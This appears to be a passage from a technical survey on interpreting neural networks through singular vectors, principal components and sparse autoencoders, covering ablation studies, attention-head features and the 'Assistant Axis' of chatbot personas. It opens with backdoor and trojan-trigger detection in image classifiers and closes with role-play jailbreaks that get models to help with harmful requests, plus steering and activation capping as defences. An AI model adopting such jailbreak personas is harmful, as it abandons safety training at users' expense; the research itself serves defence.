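A subgroup can also appear in untampered data. In two of Tamang's five runs on clean CIFAR-10, activation clustering flagged 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000 images. It flagged none in the other three. Tamang suggests that some networks may separate near-duplicates or visual subtypes within a class. A backdoored class has such natural variation too. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) notes that the target class's detection score combines the effects of the trigger and the class's own features.

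A singular direction is easier to interpret when the trigger is already known. *Lightweight Spectral Subspace Filtering for Trojan-Resilient AI Inference Engines* (2026) compares the activations of samples that carry the trigger with the average for clean samples, then applies an SVD. This can locate where the activations differ, but it doesn't test whether the method would find an unknown backdoor. It also doesn't show that the trigger works through that direction, which would require removing the direction from the activations and checking whether the trigger still works.

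## Removal experiments: singular vectors of weights set against those of activations

To test whether a network uses a direction, researchers can remove it and measure how much the network's performance drops. For a weight matrix, they set one singular value to zero and multiply the SVD factors back together, so the layer no longer responds to that direction. These experiments help separate three claims that are easy to confuse: that training shaped a direction, that the network's performance depends on it, and that it has a single meaning.

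### Outliers as traces of training

Most networks start from random weights that follow the Marchenko-Pastur law, so departures from the law in a finished network are signs of training. *Locating Information in Large Language Models via Random Matrix Theory* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024; later revised as *Small Singular Values Matter*) describes how Martin and Mahoney used weight spectra in 2021 to study how image-recognition models learn. Related work by Martin suggested that large outliers are a sign of a well-trained matrix. Thamm and colleagues found that networks trained in the lazy regime kept the spectrum of random weights and generally performed worse than networks trained in the rich regime. Studying weight spectra is attractive because it requires no data.

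*Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices* tested where in the spectrum of singular values the learned information lies. It trained image networks on CIFAR-10 with some of the labels shuffled. A network can learn a general rule from the correct labels, but it has to memorise the shuffled ones. The paper then set singular values to zero, starting with the smallest, and tracked accuracy on the training images.

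In one convolutional layer of a network trained on correct labels, accuracy fell only after about 90% of the singular values were removed. When all the labels were random, accuracy dropped sharply once more than 30% were removed. Accuracy on new images depended only on the largest singular values. The general rule therefore seems to lie in the largest singular values, and the memorised labels mostly in the intermediate ones.

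This suggests a way to repair a network trained on faulty labels. When 40% of the labels were shuffled, removing about 90% of the singular values from a fully connected network improved its accuracy on new images by up to 2.5%. Also shrinking the largest values, to undo the inflation caused by noise, raised the gain to up to 6%. The repair stopped working when the researchers trained the network for much longer than it needed to fit its training data. They think the rule and the memorised labels had by then become mixed in the spectrum.

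The vectors that held the memorised labels looked random on the bell-curve test, so looking random is poor evidence that training did not change a vector. Being an outlier is still good evidence that training did change it.

### Where weights and activations overlap

Most language models are transformers, which alternate between attention layers and fully connected layers. In an attention layer, several attention heads move information between tokens. The query and key matrices determine which tokens a head draws on, and the value matrix determines what it takes from them. The attention-output matrix combines the results from all the heads. A fully connected layer then processes each token separately. In BERT, the first matrix of this layer, called "intermediate dense", expands each token's activation from 768 numbers to 3,072.

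A layer with weight matrix $W$ turns an incoming activation $x$ into

$$Wx = \sum_i s_i\,(v_i\cdot x)\,u_i$$

so the right singular vectors $v_i$ are the directions along which the layer reads its input. Staats and colleagues compared them with the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix of the incoming activations, which they measured on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each singular vector, they kept the highest overlap with any eigenvector.

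In the intermediate dense matrix of BERT's first block, the overlap was above 0.5 for vectors at both ends of the spectrum, compared with about 0.12 expected by chance. Vectors inside the Marchenko-Pastur range overlapped much less. The query and key matrices had large outliers that also matched activation directions, while the value and attention-output matrices had smaller outliers and little overlap. The spectra of Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar contrast, with many outliers in the query matrices and few in the attention-output matrices.

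The way gradient descent works helps explain the overlap. If a layer receives inputs $x_n$ and the error signals at its output are $\delta_n$, one training step with step size $\eta$ changes its weights by

$$\Delta W = -\eta\sum_n \delta_n x_n^\top$$

Every training update to a layer's weights is a combination of the layer's inputs, so updates tend to be large in directions where the inputs are large. Sonthalia et al. (2025), in *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them*, show that two simple patterns dominate the gradient of the input weights, and that one of them aligns with a dominant direction in the data. Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, propose more broadly that six alignment relations govern how most hidden layers form their representations.

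Overlap can therefore arise whether or not the direction is useful. In Chowers and Weiss's experiments, first-layer filters followed the image statistics even when the labels were random. Also, the covariance formula that Staats and colleagues use doesn't subtract the average activation, so one of the matching directions may mostly reflect that average.

Low overlap is hard to interpret too, because the measure compares each singular vector with only one eigenvector at a time. A singular vector that mixes two eigenvectors equally has an overlap of 0.71 with each, but one that mixes 50 equally has an overlap of only 0.14, close to chance. A layer could therefore read from an important 50-dimensional space without any of its singular vectors matching a single eigenvector. Staats and colleagues conclude that BERT's value and attention-output matrices did not learn features in the way the other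 matrices did. Comparing whole spaces instead of single vectors would be a fairer test of that conclusion.

### Removing a tenth of the spectrum at a time

Removing one singular value from a whole transformer has a negligible effect, so Staats and colleagues sorted each matrix's singular values by size and divided them into ten equal groups. They fine-tuned BERT on BoolQ five times, reaching an average accuracy of 73.6%. Always answering "yes" scores about 62%, so accuracy could fall only about 12 points before reaching that baseline. They then removed one group at a time from all matrices of one type, such as every query matrix, and measured accuracy again.

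For every type of matrix, removing the largest tenth of the singular values did the most damage. This is partly to be expected, because it also changes the matrix most. In a random 768 by 768 matrix, the largest tenth accounts for about 31% of the sum of the squared weights, and the smallest tenth for less than 0.1%.

Surprisingly, removing the smallest tenth of the singular values from the intermediate dense matrices also caused a large drop. These values are small only relative to the others. In a random matrix of the same shape, 768 by 3,072, the smallest singular value is about a third of the largest, and the smallest tenth accounts for about 3% of the squared weights. Even so, if all directions mattered equally, removing the smallest tenth should do less damage than removing any other tenth, because it changes the matrix least.

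A direction with a small singular value can matter partly because its effect on the output also depends on the activations. Suppose activations typically have a size of 10 along a direction with singular value 0.3, and a size of 1 along a direction with singular value 1.5. The first direction contributes 10 × 0.3 = 3 to the output, and the second contributes 1 × 1.5 = 1.5. Ranking the two by singular value alone would put them in the wrong order. This explanation is consistent with the high overlap between the activations and the singular vectors with the smallest singular values in the intermediate dense matrices.

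In the final version of their paper, Staats and colleagues report that removing the singular values that deviate from the law harms language models' text prediction much more than removing values from the middle of the spectrum. They also propose a linear random-matrix model to explain how small singular values can carry more information than larger ones.

*Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) decomposes the matrices that convert tokens into activations and activations into token scores. It finds that signals along the singular vectors with the smallest singular values cause attention sinks. These are tokens that attract a large share of a model's attention regardless of their content.

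#### Learned but not needed, needed but not learned

In BERT's key matrices, the singular vectors with small singular values clearly differ from random ones, but removing them had no significant effect on accuracy on BoolQ. It did reduce accuracy on another task, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Staats and colleagues conclude that this part of what BERT learned in pre-training isn't needed for BoolQ. A removal experiment on one task can therefore show that a direction matters, but it can't show that a direction is useless, since another task may need it.

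Conversely, removing large parts of the random-looking middle of the spectrum seriously reduced performance. To explain this, Staats and colleagues consider a network in which one layer keeps its random starting weights throughout training. The other layers learn to use that layer's output, so changing the layer harms performance even though it has learned nothing. In a small image classifier, matrices that had learned features withstood the removal of small and intermediate singular values much better than nearly random ones did. A drop in accuracy therefore does not by itself show that the removed directions contained learned information.

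These results also differ from those of Li and colleagues, who found that removing the leading directions of a language model's activations hardly affected its answers to science questions. The leading directions of the weights differ from those of the activations, and the two experiments used different models and tasks.

### Removal before and after fine-tuning

Earlier studies found that removing small singular values harmed models that had already been fine-tuned, but improved some models that were tested on a benchmark without fine-tuning. Staats and colleagues tested whether the order of removal and fine-tuning explains this disagreement. They removed one tenth of the singular values at a time from all of BERT's matrices except the embeddings, either before or after fine-tuning on BoolQ.

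When Staats and colleagues removed the smallest tenth of the singular values and then fine-tuned, the final accuracy stayed within the normal variation between runs. When they fine-tuned first, the same removal caused a significant drop in accuracy. According to the final version of their paper, the smallest tenth can be the third most influential part of the spectrum once a model has been fine-tuned. Removing the largest tenth did great damage in either order.

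They interpret this as evidence that fine-tuning mainly changes the smallest singular values and their vectors. But the result could also arise because fine-tuning can repair the damage only when the removal comes first. The smallest singular values might have mattered just as much before fine-tuning. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could measure how much fine-tuning changes each part of the spectrum, or test the pre-trained model on its original task immediately after the removal.

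Staats and colleagues also speculate that the effects of alignment, the training that makes a model behave as its developers intend, may be stored in small singular values, so compressing an aligned model could undo them. They did not test this on an aligned model. Caution about compressing a fine-tuned model still seems sound, because their experiment shows that compression can damage parts that looked safe to remove before fine-tuning.

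### Reading singular vectors as words

None of these experiments shows what a singular vector means. In 2022, researchers tried to find out by translating the singular vectors of GPT-2's weights into words. Many of the weight matrices add their output directly to the activations that eventually reach the output layer. A left singular vector of such a matrix has as many coordinates as a token's output vector, so its inner product with each output vector shows which tokens it favours.

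The resulting lists often had a clear theme. In GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, one late attention head had separate vectors for writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. Another dealt mostly with places, but one of its vectors was for the names of computer operating systems. A third had a vector for fire whose opposite direction was for ice. In the later layers, the researchers judged 70% to 80% of the 50 leading vectors to be interpretable. The first vector usually just separated common tokens from rare ones. Matrices of random numbers produced no themes.

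They also removed single vectors, using a prompt that strongly suggested the word "fire". Removing the fire vector lowered the probability of that word more than removing other vectors from the same head did, while removing a vector associated with ice raised it. But changing one head rarely changed what the model wrote, because many layers contribute to the same prediction.

Other researchers raised several objections:

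- When singular values are nearly equal, their vectors mix easily, so the themes might be arbitrary. A closer look at the spectrum showed that the values were reasonably well separated, which makes this less of a concern.
- The SVD of a simple table of words and documents also gives themed lists. Clear themes may therefore reflect which words appear together and need not show what the head computes.
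- A matrix has at most as many singular vectors as dimensions, so the method can't recover all the features of a model that stores more features than that.
- Nobody had measured how much of the model's performance depended on the interpretable vectors, for example by removing all the others.

The second objection seems the most serious, because decomposing text statistics alone produces groups such as months and verbs. Random numbers are also a weak comparison. A better one would randomly mix the singular vectors of a single head, which keeps the space the head writes to but changes the directions within it. If the mixtures gave equally clear themes, the singular vectors would not be special directions in that space.

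Translation into words also misses anything that barely affects the token scores. For example, it misses the signals behind attention sinks, because they lie along the smallest singular vectors of the vocabulary matrices. The method also failed on query and key matrices, perhaps because attention often depends more on grammar or position than on the meaning of words.

### When attention heads align with features

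Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, studied the query and key matrices without translating them into words. When a head compares a query token with activation $r$ and a key token with activation $s$, it computes a score

$$r^\top\Omega s = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(r\cdot u_k)(v_k\cdot s)$$

where $\Omega$ combines the query and key matrices, and $\sigma_k$, $u_k$ and $v_k$ are its singular values and vectors. A higher score means more attention. Each term is large only if the query token lies along $u_k$ and the key token along $v_k$, so a pair of singular vectors could act as a detector for a pair of features.

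#### A toy model with known features

This was tested in a toy model where the features could be seen. The model represents 20 features as directions in 10 dimensions, and each token is a sum of the features present in it. The model has to reconstruct which features a token contains, while an attention head learns to attend from query tokens that contain one chosen feature to key tokens that contain another.

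After training, the head had one large singular value, and its left and right singular vectors lined up with the two chosen features. Those features also became perpendicular to all the others, which removes interference when the model reconstructs the token. In a larger version with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the head learned 20 pairs of features, each with a different target strength. All 20 pairs aligned with singular vectors, and the singular values followed the target strengths. In a run with four pairs, the strongest pair aligned first, by about step 1,500 of 10,000.

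The setup favours a match, however. Every chosen feature belongs to only one pair, and the pairs have different strengths. If two pairs had equal strength, the singular values would be tied and the vectors could mix. If a head should respond to either of two perpendicular key features, $y_1$ or $y_2$, when the same query feature $x$ is present, the simplest solution is

$$\Omega = x\,(y_1+y_2)^\top$$

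Its right singular vector is the average direction of $y_1$ and $y_2$, and its overlap with each is only 0.71. Real heads may well have such many-to-one patterns.

#### Conditions for alignment

Franco and colleagues also give a formula for a head that looks for a single pair of features, $x$ in the query token and $y$ in the key token:

$$\Omega \propto (\Sigma_X^{-1}x)(\Sigma_Y^{-1}y)^\top$$

Here $\Sigma_X$ is the sum of $x_ix_i^\top$ over all features that can occur in query tokens, and $\Sigma_Y$ is the same for key tokens. If the features spread evenly in all directions, these matrices don't change the directions, so the singular vectors match the features exactly.

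If not, the difference can be large. Suppose there are only two query features, (1,0) and (0.8,0.6), and the head detects the first. The formula gives the singular vector (0.6,−0.8). This vector is perpendicular to the second feature, so the head does not respond to that feature, but its overlap with the first is only 0.6. The singular vector is the best direction for detecting the first feature, but it differs from the direction that represents that feature. Multiplying the vector by $\Sigma_X$ recovers the feature's direction, but this requires knowing how all the features are arranged.

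The proof also covers only a head that learns by copying a "teacher" head whose singular vectors already have the form in the formula. The theorem shows that training recovers these vectors. It doesn't show that a head trained directly to predict which features are present would end up with the same ones, although the formula is the best squared-error fit to that task.

A further theorem covers features that are slightly uneven. Its guarantee is informative only when a measure of unevenness, which is zero for evenly spread features, is below about 0.11. Franco and colleagues measured values of 10 to 55 in GPT-2, using the directions of sparse autoencoders as stand-ins for the features, so the guarantee is uninformative there. In the toy model, the average overlap stayed above 0.75 even when they stretched the features about as much as in GPT-2. But each overlap is the best match among ten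 singular vectors in ten dimensions, and a random direction would score about 0.61 on the same measure.

#### Sparse contributions in real models

The features of a real model are unknown, so Franco and colleagues tested an indirect prediction. If singular vectors align with features and only a few relevant features are present, a few terms of the sum should account for most of a head's attention score. Attention depends on how a token's score compares with those of other tokens, so they first subtracted the other tokens' average score.

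The experiments used prompts such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom handed the bag to", which the model should continue with "Anna", and examined heads already known to take part in this task. In Pythia-160M, the contributions became concentrated in a few terms during training. Randomly rotating the singular vectors while keeping the singular values the same removed this effect, so the concentration comes from the particular directions and not from a few large singular values. The translation into words lacked this kind of control.

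In the Pythia heads, one to four of the 64 singular vectors were typically enough to account for the score. The numbers were similarly small for most GPT-2 heads on 128 prompts. This count can understate how many vectors contribute, because contributions can cancel. For example, terms of 5, 4, 3, −3 and −4 add up to 5, so the count is one even though all five terms are large. In some heads, the score showed little concentration in a few vectors.

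Concentrated contributions show that singular vectors are a convenient basis for describing what a head does on a prompt, but not that each vector has one meaning. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that some vectors may align with a direction that many features share. They did not themselves examine the features of real models, but cite earlier studies in which features found this way were interpretable and affected the models' behaviour.

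Their toy model also gives a specific reason for doubt. When a head had to detect more pairs of features than it had dimensions, the strongest pairs kept their own singular vectors, while the weakest shared the vector with the smallest singular value. In Pythia, the largest contributions often came from vectors with some of the smallest singular values. If real heads also have to detect more pairs than they have dimensions, the vectors that contribute most on a given prompt may be the ones most likely to combine several features.

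## Tests in networks whose features are known

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a model like Pythia or GPT-2, so matching singular vectors to its features always involves some guesswork. Researchers can avoid the guesswork by training a network to compute features they chose. Franco and colleagues did this for the weights of an attention head. Similar experiments on activations show that a feature can be essential to a network's task and still hardly appear in the leading principal components.

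### Two features with equal roles and unequal variance

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small fully connected networks on lists of 32 binary inputs. Each network had two outputs, one for an easy feature (the value of a single input) and one for a hard feature (whether the sum of four other inputs was odd). The remaining 27 inputs were irrelevant. By the end of training, both outputs were always correct on new inputs.

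The researchers then examined the layer just before the outputs. The two features have the same role there, because the network only has to read each of them off with a linear classifier. To measure how strongly the layer represents a feature, they predicted the activations from the feature's value. If $\phi$ is the centred activation for an input, $f$ the value of the feature and $W$ the best linear prediction, the share of variance that the feature explains is

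$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \|\phi - Wf\|^2}{\text{average of } \|\phi\|^2}$$

The follow-up paper, *Representation biases*, reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. Each feature is present in half the inputs, so its share of the variance is proportional to the squared distance between the average activation with the feature and the average without it. That distance was therefore about three times as large for the easy feature. The output layer can compensate by giving the hard feature larger weights, so the imbalance doesn't have to reduce accuracy.

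Both directions affect the outputs. When Lampinen and colleagues moved the activations far enough along the easy feature's direction, the network reversed only its answers about the easy feature, and did so for every input. Moving the activations along the hard feature's direction reversed only the answers about the hard feature, unless the change was extremely large. Reversing those answers took a much smaller change, as one would expect from the hard feature's smaller share of the variance.

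### Why the easy feature takes up more variance

The gap in variance is partly due to the order of learning. The networks learned the easy feature almost immediately, and its variance kept growing long after they had mastered it, especially while they were improving fastest on the hard feature. When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on the hard feature before adding the easy one, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated.

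The other cause is that a nonlinear feature can be computed in several ways. Take exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. A network could compute it from a unit that detects "at least one" and a unit that detects "both", or from a unit for "only the first" and a unit for "only the second":

| Inputs | At least one | Both | Only the first | Only the second | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
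| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A network with the units "at least one" and "both" has the same activations for (0,1) and (1,0). A network with the units "only the first" and "only the second" has different activations for those inputs, but the same activations for (0,0) and (1,1). Neither network's activations can be reconstructed from the other's. In both networks, XOR explains only a third of the two units' variance, even though the units do nothing except compute it.

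To allow for this, Lampinen and colleagues predicted the activations from all 16 combinations of the four relevant inputs, rather than from the hard feature's value alone. A large gap remained when the networks learned both features together. When the networks had learned the hard feature first, the gap disappeared, and in some cases the hard feature scored slightly higher. This measure favors the hard feature because it counts everything the layer represents about the four inputs.

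Features present in 10% of the inputs also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in half. This is partly because a yes-or-no feature present with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for the common features and 0.09 for the rare ones. Even if both moved the activations by the same distance, a rare feature would explain only 36% as much variance as a common one.

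The preference for easy features is common but not universal. Lampinen and colleagues trained image networks to report the colour, texture and shape of an object. Plain convolutional networks and ResNets both learned colour first, but the ResNets ended up representing shape most strongly, while the plain networks represented colour most strongly. In small fully connected networks, the preference reversed slightly when training combined the Adam optimiser with moderate dropout, which randomly switches off units. So a feature's rank among the principal components can depend on the network's design and training method, even when its role in the task stays the same.

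### What principal components and similarity scores miss

In the network with two features, a plot of the first two principal components shows the inputs in two clear clusters according to the easy feature, with no visible effect of the hard feature. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only these two components, the network's accuracy was still perfect on the easy feature but no better than chance on the hard one. Accuracy on the hard feature rose above chance only when they kept at least four components. Training the network on additional easy features pushed the hard one into later components.

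Removing the leading components had the opposite effect, and the hard feature survived better than the easy one. Li and colleagues found that language models stayed accurate on science questions after the top 50 components were removed. One possible explanation is that the features needed for those questions also had low variance, but they didn't identify those features.

The imbalance also distorts comparisons between networks. If we ignore all other variation and apply the earlier formula for linear CKA, a network with 50% of its variance on the easy feature and 5% on the hard one scores 0.995 against a network that represents only the easy feature, but 0.10 against one that represents only the hard feature. Lampinen and colleagues found the same kind of error with representational similarity analysis, which compares how far apart two networks place each pair of inputs. Two networks that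 both computed hard features looked less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only easy ones. Measuring the distances by angle instead of length did not fix this.

A feature's variance in the activations can still influence later learning, even if it is a poor measure of the feature's importance to the original task. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the activations to predict a label that depended equally on both features. When both features predicted the label well, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one.

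### Decoding joined to intervention

Activations can hide a feature much more thoroughly than this. *Representation biases* gives the example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A toy version adds single digits, using arithmetic that wraps around after 9. To encrypt 3 and 4, we add the secret digits 5 and 9, which gives 8 and 3. The computer adds these and gets 1. Subtracting both secrets from 1 gives 7, which is 3 + 4. If we choose new secrets at random each time, every encrypted digit is equally likely whatever the original was, so the principal components of the encrypted digits contain no information about the originals.

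Real homomorphic encryption extends this to any calculation built from additions and multiplications. It shows that a system can compute with a feature that no simple analysis of its internal states would find, but it is not evidence that trained networks do this. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and limits on computation may also push networks towards simpler formats.

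The paper adopts a practical standard, under which a pattern of activity represents a feature if researchers can reliably decode the feature from it and if changing the pattern changes the system's behaviour in the expected way. Both features in the two-output network meet this standard. So a principal component that passes both tests reveals something about the network, whatever its rank.

Passing the tests doesn't show that the list of features is complete, because researchers usually choose where to intervene by first looking for strong patterns. Researchers who looked only at the first two components of the two-output network would have confirmed the easy feature by intervening, and might have stopped there. A strong intervention can also overwhelm other mechanisms that normally contribute to the same behaviour. The paper recommends describing the behaviour as fully as possible. Anyone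 who knew that the network had two outputs would notice that the leading components explained only one of them. This check is much harder for a language model, which has a very large number of behaviours.

### Three features in a plane

Low variance is not the only reason singular vectors can miss a feature. Under superposition, a layer has more features than dimensions, and the features can all be equally strong. Take three features in a two-dimensional layer, pointing 120 degrees apart:

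$$f_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad f_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad f_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

Suppose that exactly one is active at a time and that all three are equally common. The average activation is zero, and stacking the three vectors as the rows of a matrix $X$ gives

$$X^\top X = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The two singular values are equal, so the singular vectors are arbitrary. More data would not help, because activations spread evenly around a circle, with no separate features, would have exactly the same covariance.

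A researcher who measured overlaps might not notice the failure. The three features lie on lines 60 degrees apart, so every direction in the plane is within 30 degrees of one of them. Any singular vector the software returned would therefore have an overlap of at least 0.87 with some feature.

Unequal frequencies break the tie, but the principal components still do not recover all three features. If $f_1$ occurs half the time and the others a quarter of the time each, the first principal component is exactly $f_1$. The second is the vertical direction, which contrasts $f_2$ with $f_3$ and matches neither. If instead $f_1$ occurs 20% of the time and the others 40% each, this contrast becomes the first component. Whether the first component is a feature or a contrast between two features therefore depends only on how often each feature occurs.

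### Sparse autoencoders without the perpendicularity requirement

A plot of the activations in this example would immediately reveal three separate points. The information is in the data, but not in the covariance matrix. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) try to recover it by assuming that only a few features are active at once. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used a version that turns an activation $x$ into coefficients $c$ and then into a reconstruction $\hat x$:

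$$c = \text{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat x = M^\top c$$

The rows of $M$ are the dictionary directions, each with length 1. Training minimises

$$\|x-\hat x\|^2 + \alpha\sum_i |c_i|$$

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises using many or large coefficients. The directions need not be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than dimensions.

For the three features, we can use $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ as the rows of $M$ and set $b$ to zero. When $f_1$ is active, $Mx$ is $(1, -\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$. The ReLU sets the negative entries to zero, so the reconstruction is exactly $f_1$. A dictionary with the horizontal and vertical directions and their opposites can also reconstruct all three points, but $f_2$ and $f_3$ then need coefficients that add up to 1.37 instead of 1. The penalty is therefore lower for the true features. Sparsity is essential, because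 when $f_1$ and $f_2$ are active together, this autoencoder reconstructs their sum at half its proper length.

#### How SAEs compared with principal components

Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on the activations of small Pythia models and compared them with several alternatives, including principal components, random directions and independent component analysis. To score a direction, they asked GPT-4 to describe it based on texts that activated it. A language model then used the description to predict the direction's activation on other texts, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

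On average, SAE directions in the early layers scored much higher than the alternatives, including principal components. The advantage shrank with depth and almost disappeared in the last layer. Individual scores varied widely. Among the first five directions in one dictionary, a direction for the letter "W" scored 0.55, while one described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

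They also tested the directions on the task that Franco and colleagues studied, in which a model must work out who receives something. If Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives away a snack, the model should name Bob. They replaced parts of the model's activations with values from a version of the sentence that mentioned Vanessa instead of Bob, and measured how closely the predictions matched those for the new sentence. Reaching the same match took fewer and smaller changes with the SAE directions than with principal components. An autoencoder without the sparsity penalty didn't have this advantage, so it seems to come from sparsity and not just from having a learned dictionary. But the sparser dictionaries reconstructed the activations less accurately, which limited how closely the predictions could match with any number of changes.

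#### The same scores in random networks

A high interpretability score is weaker evidence than it first appeared. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same average size and spread. A language model described each SAE direction and used the description to judge whether highlighted words in new texts activated that direction.

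In many settings, the random models scored about as well as the trained ones. The gap was wider in the smallest models. This agrees with an earlier study of one-layer transformers, in which the same kind of score separated trained networks from random ones. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave a word a new random vector each time it appeared.

Heap and colleagues suggest that text has a sparse structure, because any given concept appears rarely, and that random layers preserve it. If an input is $x = Dz$, where $z$ lists a few active features and the columns of $D$ are their directions, a layer with weights $W$ produces $Wx = (WD)z$. The directions change, but the same few features stay active. In their toy simulations, random nonlinear layers also seemed to make the structure sparser. They leave open whether preserving sparsity or adding it matters more in random transformers.

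In random models, an SAE direction tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens, however deep the layer was. In trained models, the directions in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as we would expect of more abstract features. A direction that responds to a single token is easy to describe, so it can score well without reflecting anything the network learned.

This weakens Cunningham and colleagues' comparison of scores, but not their test with Bob and Vanessa, which depends on a task that a random model can't do. Principal components also reflect patterns in the input, so they need the same control. If a component has the same meaning in a randomised copy of the network, that meaning did not come from training.

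SAEs also favour high variance. They minimise squared error, which, as Lampinen and colleagues point out, rewards reconstructing strong features. In their two-output network, capturing the easy feature would reduce the error about ten times as much as capturing the hard one. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, similarly note that principal components and SAEs both impose their own cut-offs, which may not match the finest detail the network has learned.

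#### Features that fill a plane

Principal components can do better than an SAE when a feature needs more than one direction. For instance, language models represent the months as a circle. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) proves that an SAE needs many directions to represent such a feature accurately if it may use only a few at a time. Two perpendicular directions are enough for a full circle if both can be active together. If only one can be active at a time, in positive or negative amounts, the SAE needs 16 directions to keep the error within 10%, and 158 to keep it within 1%.

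In the language model Mistral-7B, Dalili and Mahdavi counted 77 SAE directions that responded to the names of months. The principal components of the activations for those names showed all the months together in a ring. Moving an activation around the ring changed the model's predictions of month names, so the ring's plane affects the model's behaviour as well as containing information. But they found the ring by analysing only activations for months, and the principal components of activations from general text would probably not isolate it. Their own method, which gives each feature a small group of directions, captured the full ring in one group, but it reconstructed activations less accurately than standard SAEs in comparisons on GPT-2.

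### Smooth curves from a random walk

Researchers also apply principal component analysis to a network's weights during training. They build a matrix in which each row holds all the weights at one step. Plotting the rows along the top components often shows a smooth curve, as if training followed a simple path. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that a purely random walk produces such curves too.

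Suppose a point in a space with very many dimensions takes $n$ independent random steps of length 1. In so many dimensions, the steps are almost perpendicular to one another. The inner product of the positions at two times is therefore close to the number of steps they share, which is the earlier of the two times. The matrix of these inner products is practically the same for every such walk, and after centring its eigenvectors are cosine waves. The position along component $k$ at time $t$ is proportional to

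$$\cos\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right), \qquad \text{with a share of the variance of } \frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}$$

A random walk through thousands of dimensions has no target. Its first principal component nevertheless moves steadily from one end to the other, which looks like progress towards a goal, and accounts for 61% of the variance. The second accounts for 15% and goes out and back, so plotting the two against each other gives a parabola.

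Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared a random walk with the weights of a ResNet-50 during training on ImageNet. For 1,500 steps in the middle of training, the plots looked almost identical to those of a random walk, except that the first component accounted for a larger share of the variance. This suggests that the weights drifted consistently in one direction as well as moving randomly. Of these features, only the drift is evidence of learning, because a random walk also produces the smooth curve and the small number of dominant components.

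The same caution applies to other ordered data. Karkada and colleagues' curve for historical years also consists of waves, because years close together have similar embeddings. The curve shows that the embeddings reflect the order of the years, but its smooth shape follows from the similarity of neighbouring years, so it isn't separate evidence of a special mechanism for time.

### A leading component that changes behaviour

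Some leading components do clearly affect behaviour. The best-documented case concerns the characters that chatbots can play. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They listed 275 roles, such as "consultant", "ghost" and "bard", and wrote five instructions for each. They paired each instruction with the same 240 questions, which gave 1,200 responses per role. Another language model judged whether each response was fully, partly or not at all in character.

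Lu and colleagues averaged a middle layer's activations over the responses. This gave 377 to 463 role vectors per model, because many roles had separate vectors for full and partial role-play. They then computed the principal components of these vectors. Explaining 70% of the variance took 4 components in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama.

In all three models, the first component had fantastical characters at one end and roles such as "evaluator" and "consultant" at the other. The order of the roles along it was very similar across models, with correlations above 0.92. The models' ordinary "Assistant" character was not among the roles, but its activations were almost at the edge of the range on this component and near the middle on the others. The third component differed greatly between some of the models.

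The study's design may have helped make this component come first. In the partly in-character responses, the model still described itself as an AI, so comparing them with the fully in-character ones adds variation in how Assistant-like the responses are. Averaging over identical questions also removes most variation in content. In ordinary conversations, all the components together explained only 19% to 34% of the variance in activations. So the first component is the main way these role vectors differ, but it may not be a leading component of the model's activations in general.

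#### Steering and capping

Lu and colleagues also computed a more direct version of the axis by subtracting the average activation for fully in-character roles from the average Assistant activation. At the middle layer, this contrast vector's overlap with the first principal component was above 0.71 in every model. They ran their main experiments with the contrast vector and repeated most of them with the principal component.

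Pushing the activations away from the Assistant end made the models more likely to lose their usual identity. When told to act as an economist, Qwen normally still said that Alibaba had developed it, but after steering, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Pushing towards the Assistant end made the models more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. The jailbreaks in this test asked the model to play a character who would help with harmful requests, and they succeeded 65% to 89% of the time without steering. Steering with the principal component had similar effects to steering with the contrast vector.

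A gentler method, activation capping, intervenes only when an activation has moved too far from the Assistant end. If $v$ is the unit vector of the axis and $\tau$ the lowest value allowed, it replaces each activation $h$ with

$$h - v\cdot\min(h\cdot v-\tau,\;0)$$

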